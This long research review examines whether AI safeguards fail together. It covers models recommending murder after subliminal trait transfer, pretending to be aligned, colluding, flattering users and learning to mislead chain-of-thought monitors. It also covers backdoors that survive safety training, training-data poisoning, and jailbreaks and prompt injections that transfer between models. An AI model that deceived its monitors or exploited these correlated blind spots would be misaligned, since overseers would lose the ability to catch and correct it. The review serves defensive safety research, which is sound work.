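Language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Two companies can gather this text separately and still end up with many of the same pages. A subject the web covers badly may then be a weak point for both companies' models and any classifiers made from them.

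The clearest evidence comes from computer code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62 percent contained security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Models may also share weaknesses in some human languages. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. A classifier trained on the same text would probably be weaker in those languages too, but the finding concerns only chatbots.

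An attacker could also exploit the overlap. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can compromise it. If several developers collect the pages where an attacker plants such documents, they could all train their models on them. The poisoning experiments that Ghanem describes mostly concern code-completion models, so the threat to a whole safeguard stack is still an inference.

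### The base model

A developer can make an assistant, a safety classifier and a grader (a model that scores other models' answers) from one base model. If the base model doesn't recognize a piece of technical jargon as dangerous, all three may miss it.

Language models can recognize text they produced and score it higher than human judges do, according to work by Panickssery and colleagues that Ghanem cites. A grader made from the same base model as the assistant may therefore pass faults that a different grader would catch. However, this scoring bias doesn't show that a classifier and an assistant miss the same dangerous requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the shared-model explanation on safeguards and did not confirm it.

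### How a trait passes between related models

Related models can also affect one another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher", a copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, to favor owls. They had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list, and kept 10,000. They then trained a "student", a second copy of the same model, on those lists. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Training on numbers from a copy without the owl instruction had no such effect.

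The same thing happened with a dangerous trait. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and anything another GPT-4.1 model flagged as even slightly suspect, which eliminated 56 percent of the solutions. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 8 percent of the time, and some of these answers recommended murder. The rate was below 1 percent for copies trained on solutions from well-behaved models.

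The researchers looked for traces of the traits in the filtered data in three ways. They read the most frequent outputs themselves, asked a model to look for hints, and put the data into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably worked. All three relied on the data having meaning, but the signal was apparently in statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader.

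A trait passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model or a closely matched one. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small step d. For a given input, let the matrix J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is proportional to JᵀJd. The product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

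d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input, and almost always moves partly along it. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the expression is no longer a square. The theorem covers only one small step, but real training takes many, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

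Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is stable. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training only a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In openly available models, the effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. At the rank where the effect was strongest, a model whose teacher favored wolves named the wolf 50 percent of the time under the system prompt used in its training and 13 percent of the time without a system prompt, not far above its original 9 percent.

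The dispute is unresolved. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a July 2026 post whose title claims that the effect occurs at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the objection applies to those experiments. The effect may also be broader than they found. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher answers a wide range of prompts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also acquire traits related to the teacher's, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the claim to backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

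If a developer uses its assistant to write training examples for a classifier or grader made from the same base model, an unwanted trait in the assistant could weaken the safeguard meant to catch it. Filtering the examples might not help. This is an extrapolation, because Cloud and colleagues didn't train a safety classifier this way. Their result also concerns traits that pass through training data, so it isn't evidence that two models fail together merely because they have the same base.

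### The policy, the labels and the tests

Some AI companies write a specification of how their models should behave, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a guide for training, evaluation and outputs. If its writers overlook a kind of harm, refusal training and the classifier won't cover it, and the tests won't reveal the gap because testers will write no prompts about it. Every layer can then work as intended and still let the harm through.

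Drawing the line between harmless and harmful requests in the wrong place has the same effect as leaving a harm out of the policy. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats, which could come from a health official or an attacker. If the policy treats such questions as harmless, no layer will stop the attacker.

The best support for this argument comes from software. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, coding agents from different makers shared mistakes mainly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Ghanem makes the more general point that checking a product against its specification can't reveal errors in the specification. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on harm policies, but when a developer deliberately builds several layers to enforce one document, we need little proof to expect them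 to share its errors.

Labels, the judgments that mark training examples as harmful or harmless, can create a similar gap. If a developer trains refusals and classifiers on the same labeled examples, both may be weak on whatever the examples omit. Test prompts from the same source will then make both look strong. Ghanem cites a test by Ding and colleagues of a model that detects security flaws in code. The model scored 68 percent on a widely used benchmark, using a measure that combines how many flaws it found with how many of its alarms were right. Without the benchmark's duplicated and mislabeled examples, it scored about 3 percent. Flawed test data can thus make a model look much better than it is, though this example involved only one layer.

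### The model under every layer

A model that has begun to comply tends to continue, so its refusals depend heavily on the first few words of its answer. One early error can defeat refusal training that seemed thorough. Several other safeguards also depend on the protected model, including the classifiers that read its activations and the monitor that reads its chain of thought.

Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor and then applied three standard safety techniques: learning from human feedback, further training on good examples, and adversarial training. The backdoor survived all three, which shows how one property of a model can defeat several techniques.

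Developers can also accidentally create a dependence between layers. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring a model's chain of thought is an effective way to spot flaws in its reasoning. But if developers train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, it can learn to mislead the monitor, so training that seems to improve the model weakens the monitoring layer.

### Servers, staff and deadlines

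Dung and Mai observe that every safety technique depends on people who write code and on machines that can break. If a company runs all its classifiers on the same servers, one outage can disable them all. Ghanem adds that one configuration mistake can reach several AI systems through shared tools and instructions.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Ghanem argues that someone who reads a model's verdict before forming a view is no longer a separate check. He cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

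A rushed release could cut short refusal training, classifier tests and account reviews in the same week. Bengio and colleagues mention the argument that developers' incentives don't fit well with thorough risk assessment. That argument makes the danger plausible but doesn't measure how deadlines affect an AI company's safeguards.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among techniques that make the model itself safe, leaving out monitoring and other outside controls. Their analysis, which Dung and Mai published in conference proceedings in July 2026, covers seven techniques:

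- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
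- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the combined result trains a stronger one.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. The first two are that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety, and that capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The next three are that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, that AI systems collude, and that emergent misalignment occurs. The last two are that checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it, and that good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

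Human feedback is vulnerable to five of these conditions, all except cost and collusion. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. Adding both to human feedback therefore covers none of its five weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard way of building models, which all three techniques rely on, and to the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it.

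Debate and representation engineering largely cover each other's weaknesses. Debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering is less vulnerable than debate to capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and answers that are hard to check. Both are vulnerable to good behavior failing to carry over to new situations, as is every other technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but they would probably reduce performance so much, or need so much human labor, that companies would avoid them.

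Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It is theoretical, and some judgments in the 2025 version are unsettled. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The analysis also records only whether a technique has a real chance of failing under a given condition. Two techniques with the same weakness could still fail on different occasions, so the table can't show how correlated their failures are.

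Other evidence supports many of these weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained on human approval sometimes flatter users or give answers that even experts struggle to check. Emergent misalignment is a well-founded weakness of training with human feedback, because the experiments on it used models trained that way. Dung and Mai rely on analogy to extend it to AI feedback, because OpenAI has not said whether it also trained those models with AI feedback.

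The warning about relying on today's feedback methods is better supported than the hope of combining debate with representation engineering. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability, but Bengio and colleagues say that current methods for monitoring a model's internal computation are not robust or reliable. There are mathematical results on debate under idealized assumptions, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration in a highly capable general system.

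### When one kind of model builds, defends and tests

Ghanem applies the same concern to software. Companies increasingly use AI models to write code, review it and attack it in search of flaws. He argues that if these models have similar training data, ancestry and tools, the model reviewing the code tends to overlook the same flaws that the model writing it tends to introduce, and the model attacking it tends not to test for them.

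Ghanem describes this with the formula that Littlewood and Miller applied to two programming methods. He replaces one method's difficulty function with the builder's chance of making a mistake on a task, and the other's with the checker's chance of missing that mistake. To measure the effect, he proposes comparing how often the checker misses flaws the builder introduced with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second, the ratio is 3. If the checker's misses were independent of the builder's mistakes, the ratio would be 1. The comparison is fair only if both sets of flaws are equally hard to find.

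The argument also undermines a common way of showing independence. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires separation in technical work, management and funding, but two companies can meet all three requirements while using the same AI model. Ghanem says nobody has directly tested whether builder, defender and tester all fail together. Existing measurements cover pairs, such as two programs written by models or one model judging another.

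AI systems can find flaws without human help. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a U.S. defense research agency, they found 54 of 63 artificial flaws added to real open-source software for the contest. Because the flaws were artificial, the result doesn't show how well a model finds the mistakes it tends to make itself. Checks that don't learn from data, such as mathematical proofs, would not have the same blind spots as the model for the faults they cover.

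### Reliance on a few models

The same dependence can extend across an economy. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if finance, health care and other critical sectors rely on a few general-purpose models, a fault in one model could affect many organizations at once. It found little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that wider adoption had created more places where failures could occur. They also cited evidence that AI systems seem to process information in similar ways, so switching to a different model may provide less protection than it appears to.

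## Do different AI models make the same mistakes and fall to the same attacks?

A company might use one developer's model as its assistant and another developer's model to check the answers, hoping that the two will make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing the wrong answers that different models give to the same questions, and by checking whether attacks that defeat one model also work on others.

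### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest comparison counts how often two models give the same answer, but this doesn't show whether accurate models make the same mistakes, because they agree mostly when both are right. The table compares two hypothetical pairs of models on questions with four options.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Each model 90% accurate, independent mistakes | Each model 80% accurate, overlapping mistakes |
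|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 720 |
| Only one right | 180 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 120 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | about 3.3 | 90 |
| Same answer, right or wrong | about 813 | 810 |

Raw agreement is about 81 percent for both pairs, although the less accurate pair shares 27 times as many wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. The independent pair does so about 33 percent of the time, as expected from random choice among three wrong options. The other pair does so on 90 of 120 questions, or 75 percent.

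Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions but subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, it is

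a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

For the pair with overlapping mistakes, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.81, so κ is 0.157/0.347, or about 0.45. For the independent pair, κ is zero. This calculation is simplified. Goel and colleagues use the probability each model assigns to every option, so that a near-tie between two answers doesn't count as a firm choice.

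The first measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong, can't distinguish one pair of safety classifiers from another. A safety classifier has only two possible verdicts, so two classifiers that both pass a dangerous request always give the same wrong answer, and the measure is 100 percent for any pair. For layered safeguards, the relevant measure is how often both fail on the same input. In the example, both models are wrong on 120 questions, while independence would predict 40, and the correlation ρ from the formula for two layers is 0.5.

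### Do more accurate models share more mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards that publish each model's answer to every question. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two HELM models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choice. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

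They then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. After allowing for these features, agreement was also higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face data and about 14 on HELM, where sharing a developer added only 2.

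Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, κ. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not distort the result. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate groups had a higher κ. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A small test suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

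In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimate the probability of 568 already settled events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Spiro concluded that someone who consults all three models learns little more than someone who consults one.

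### Could the tests themselves create the overlap?

Some questions are hard for all models and make any two fail together, just as difficult inputs did for independently written programs. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity between models on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The cause of a shared failure matters little to someone relying on two models, but it does affect the remedy, because replacing one model with another of similar ability won't help with inputs that are hard for all of them.

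Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake. Suppose 2 percent of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and the models' real mistakes are independent. Two models with 60 percent accuracy would seem to agree on about 35 percent of their shared mistakes, which is close to chance. Two with 90 percent accuracy would seem to agree on about 68 percent, because most of the answers counted as shared mistakes would be correct. A few wrong keys can therefore make accurate models' errors look much more alike than weaker models' errors, which is the pattern that Kim and Goel and their colleagues reported.

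Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found wrong answer keys in existing tests, and found that the creators of new tests copy questions from old ones, errors included. Land used the answers of 114 models to seven tests to look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious, 95 percent had wrong labels. Repeating the two error studies without suspect questions would show how much of the trend remains.

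Leaked answers can also distort the results. Spiro asked recent models about events going back to 2019, so the outcomes may have been in their training data. All three models were both extremely confident and right on 27 percent of the questions, which suggests a leak. Excluding those questions barely changed the average correlation, which went from 0.77 to 0.78.

The forecasting figures have a more serious problem, because Spiro subtracted the same outcome from every model's forecast. If two people ignored the questions and each picked a probability at random between 0 and 100 percent, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75, even though their forecasts were unrelated. This is because subtracting the outcome lowers both errors by the same amount whenever an event happens. Spiro's correlations therefore can't be judged against zero. They also can't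 be compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters, unless someone calculates the human figure on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' third data set, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, has a similar weakness, because they subtracted one human rating from every model's rating of the same résumé.

Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus was much more accurate than any of the models.

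Together, the two leaderboard studies are good evidence that models from different companies share more wrong answers than chance would produce. The size of the overlap, and how fast it grows with accuracy, are less certain.

### AI judges and juries

Developers often use a model as a judge to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors bias the grades. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it inflates the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company. A model more accurate than the judge loses marks whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

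Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions, and the small Qwen model scored 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between resemblance and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the higher scores.

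The same study found that when a small model supplied the labels for training a larger one, the larger model improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand.

A jury of several judges is an obvious remedy, but shared errors reduce what each extra judge adds. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

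n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28 percent of comparisons between two AI systems, one seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

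Juries drawn from one model family do much worse than juries of independent models would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, ten jurors provide about as much information as 1.05 independent jurors. Juries that mixed families also did worse than independence would predict.

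*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confident and wrong. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, graded the same cases, and their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. In some of these cases, the label may be wrong rather than the judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that established methods of combining verdicts cannot close the gap between a panel whose judges make correlated errors and one whose judges err independently.

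### Images that fool several classifiers

The study of deliberately caused mistakes began with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Researchers found that a small change to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. The altered picture often fooled other classifiers too, even ones with a different design. Researchers call this transfer.

Researchers have offered two main explanations. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), work from 2019 found that different models tend to learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that help identify ordinary pictures but that a tiny change can disrupt. Two classifiers that rely on the same pattern will both fail when an attacker disturbs it.

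The other explanation is that different models have similar internal representations, the numbers they use to encode an input. If two models encode inputs similarly, an input that causes an error in one should also cause an error in the other.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained how similar outputs and similar internal encodings each affect whether an attack on one network works on another. They considered two networks that always give the same output for the same input but encode it differently, much as a map and a rotated copy show the same distances. An attack that changes the input must affect both networks equally, because their outputs never differ. But directly changing one network's internal numbers usually produces an attack that fails on the other.

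Let φ be the list of H internal numbers in the first network, and let the output be the weighted sum w · φ. The second network rotates φ and adjusts its weights so that the output stays the same. If an attacker applies the most damaging internal change for the first network to the second, its effect is multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and a rotated copy of w. For a random rotation, the average size of cos θ is about √(2/(πH)). With 1,000 internal numbers it is about 0.025, so on average a fortieth of the effect remains, and half the time the change helps the defender.

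Experiments by Gupta and colleagues were consistent with this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in random starting conditions. Changes to pictures that fooled one classifier also fooled the others, while changes to its internal numbers mostly did not. They also tested 16 models that accept both pictures and text. Text that defeated two of them succeeded against the others anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time, apparently more often when the models shared a language model. Two earlier teams had failed to transfer attacks hidden in pictures between models of this kind. Gupta and colleagues think this is because such models process a picture more like a change to their internal numbers than like text.

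### When do jailbreaks transfer between language models?

Text jailbreaks can transfer between models, but results vary widely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether a jailbreak transfers. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 freely available models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, collecting ten answers to each prompt. They also used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar the models' representations were. Two models counted as similar if their representations tended to place the same prompts close together.

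A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it consistently produced harmful answers from the first model over the ten tries, and if the two models had similar representations. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not rule out shared weaknesses. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among the larger models, those with at least 14 billion parameters (learned numbers). The similarity measure used harmless prompts that did not trigger refusals, so it reflects how models represent language in general, apart from their safety training.

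Ball and colleagues studied one kind of automatically generated attack on four models. The attacks that most strongly suppressed the internal pattern associated with refusing transferred best. Similarity in meaning between two harmful requests barely helped predict whether an attack on one would work on the other. Attacks developed against Llama 3.2, which was harder to defeat, worked better on Qwen than attacks developed against Qwen worked on Llama.

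A large public contest showed the same asymmetry. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 leading models running as agents with simulated tools, making about 1.8 million attempts to get them to break their rules. When the organizers tried successful attacks on the other models, attacks that had beaten more robust models were the most likely to work. Models from the same company had similar weaknesses. A selection of the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The organizers warned of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

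*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether attacks transfer between models. It reports on a contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. About 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models produced 8,648 successes, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten a Qwen model but did not transfer to any model with private weights. They chose the 95 from a larger set, so this is weak evidence of how often such attacks transfer. They also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. This may overstate transfer, because contestants who saw an attack succeed on one model could adapt it to another.

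*APort Vault* (2026) avoids that problem by replaying every attack against all 14 of its models, which had to refuse payments that their rules did not allow. At three levels of the test, 83 of the 2,809 attacks defeated at least one model:

- 43 defeated exactly one;
- 28 defeated two;
- 12 defeated three, four or five;
- none defeated more than five.

The analysis calls this limited transfer, and an attack that beat one model usually failed on the next. But the models' failures were far from independent. If the same number of successes had been spread independently, at most about four attacks would have defeated two or more models, whereas 40 did. At another level, where the prompt itself told the models to comply, 13 attacks defeated 13 of the 14 models. That bad instruction, shared by all the models, acted as a common cause of failure.

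The contests and the replay test got different results partly because they counted different attacks. The 2025 contest tested attacks that had already succeeded against leading models, while *APort Vault* counted thousands that mostly failed everywhere. Strong attacks transfer better between models, so a transfer figure means little without a description of the attacks.

In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11 to 19 percent across all the systems tested. Three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The same attacks therefore affect models differently, but these averages do not show whether the prompts that defeat one system also defeat another.

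### Models trained on the same data

Two models may fall to the same jailbreaks because of the data they learned from or because of something about their particular base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these causes. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three base models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, for 150 models in total. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers then compared how often each prompt succeeded.

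| What two models have in common | Correlation between which prompts succeed | Chance that a prompt which reliably defeats one model also reliably defeats the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75% |
| Training text, but not the base model | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

*A prompt reliably defeats a model if it succeeds at least nine times in ten. All 150 models had the same kind of safety training.*

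Chang and colleagues found that two assistants made from the same base model were vulnerable to almost the same prompts. Training a different base model on the same text produced a noticeably different set of weaknesses, and changing the text as well made little further difference. An assistant and a classifier made from the same base model may also share weaknesses, but the study did not test classifiers.

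Even models retrained with the same seed resembled the original only slightly more than models trained with a new seed did. Tiny differences in how the hardware performs calculations are probably enough to change the course of training. The training text accounted for about half of the variation in the models' overall failure rates.

The paper's title emphasizes the differences, but the remaining overlap is just as important for someone who wants two layers of defense. The correlation was 0.78 even with different base models and different training text. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, a model that shared neither its base model nor its training text failed only about 8 percent less often. Much of this overlap arises because some jailbreaks work well against every model and some harmful requests are easy to refuse. Shared safety training may also contribute, since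 none of the comparisons removed it.

The models were small, with at most one billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The software that judged the answers missed many refusals. It put the average attack success rate at 53 percent, but a check against human labels lowered that to 28 percent. The advantage of a common base model persisted when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers by hand.

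### Using one model to check another

A second model with overlapping mistakes can still be useful. In the earlier example of two imaginary models that are each 80 percent accurate, the first gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the second gives the same wrong answer on 90 of these. If a person reviews every question on which the models disagree, they will catch the first model's other 110 errors, a little over half. A developer who assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect to catch about 187, more than nine in ten.

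Choosing a checker from another company is a sensible start, because models from the same company share more errors and more weaknesses to attack. It isn't enough, because the more accurate models also share errors across companies. A developer should run the assistant and the checker on the same inputs and count the failures they share. That count can change when either model is replaced. In *APort Vault*, a company that switched models would probably have escaped one known attack, but would have gained no general protection.

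Results from question answering don't carry over directly to safeguards. Exam questions test what a model knows, while a safety classifier has to recognize dangerous requests or answers. Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, so a checker may catch a mistake it would have made itself. Exam results can also understate the risk, because they don't measure how easily an attacker can find the rare inputs on which a safeguard fails.

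The transfer studies are also limited because they mostly compare assistants with other assistants. A prompt that persuades two assistants to answer may still produce text that a separate classifier recognizes as dangerous. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers partly because developers can check and update them separately from the model. But a developer calculating how often an assistant and its classifier fail together can't use a correlation between assistants, or between exam results, as ρ.

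## How can the combined strength of AI safeguards be measured?

To learn how often their safeguards fail together, developers have to test them, and the result depends on how they run the test. Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer ten dangerous requests and can reword each one freely. The model has two safeguards, a filter that blocks odd-looking text and a classifier that blocks dangerous topics. Testers can ask three questions about them.

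| Question | Test | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker get the same requests past each layer? | Attack each layer separately and compare the requests that succeed | 7 of 10 requests succeed against both |
| Do both layers fail on the same input? | Send the wordings that beat the filter to the classifier | 1 of 8 wordings beats both |
| What gets past the whole stack? | Attack both layers while they work together | 5 of 10 requests succeed |

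The classifier catches nearly every wording that beat the filter because the attacker was trying to beat only the filter. An attacker who faces both layers will look for wordings that beat both. The two-layer correlation formula applies to the test in the middle row, but the bottom row shows what such an attacker can achieve.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

Security guides routinely recommend stacking safeguards, but according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is similar in size and age but refuses much more readily.

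The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs. Their main attack, called the search attack here, was an automated search through many wordings. They also tried a rewriting attack, which used a language model to reword the requests and made about a thirtieth as many tries. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | How it works | Search attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
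|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token statistic | Blocks unusual strings without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
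| Scrambling vote | Alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Safety classifier | Judges the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the classifier made a large difference against the search attack. It did much less against the rewriting attack, which got past it 19 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent with no safeguard. The refusal prompt was useless against the search attack but worked best against the rewriting attack. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have kept the wrong layer for the other.

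### Shared weaknesses or easy requests?

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the search attack got past each safeguard, then compared the safeguards in pairs. For the 15 pairs that don't include the classifier, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations are not clear evidence of a serious shared weakness, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline itself varied between 0.56 and 0.66 depending on which two runs they compared.

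Two runs against an unprotected model agree because some requests succeed more easily than others, much as some inputs were harder for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated this effect by controlling for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty accounted for about 71 percent of the association. This share varied by model and was only 34 percent on Llama-2.

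The safeguards often failed on the same requests, so these results don't mean that they fail independently. That overlap limits the value of stacking them, whatever its cause. The experiment can't show that the safeguards themselves cause the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find that safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model. Testing that would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same.

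The classifier let so little through that there were almost no failures to compare, so the low correlations in the six pairs that include it (0.01 to 0.11) aren't evidence that it fails differently from the other safeguards. The method is therefore least informative about strong safeguards, which are the ones developers rely on most.

On Llama-2, the baseline from two runs was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the first result. After a third run, the baseline averaged 0.30 and eight pairs exceeded it. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation substantially.

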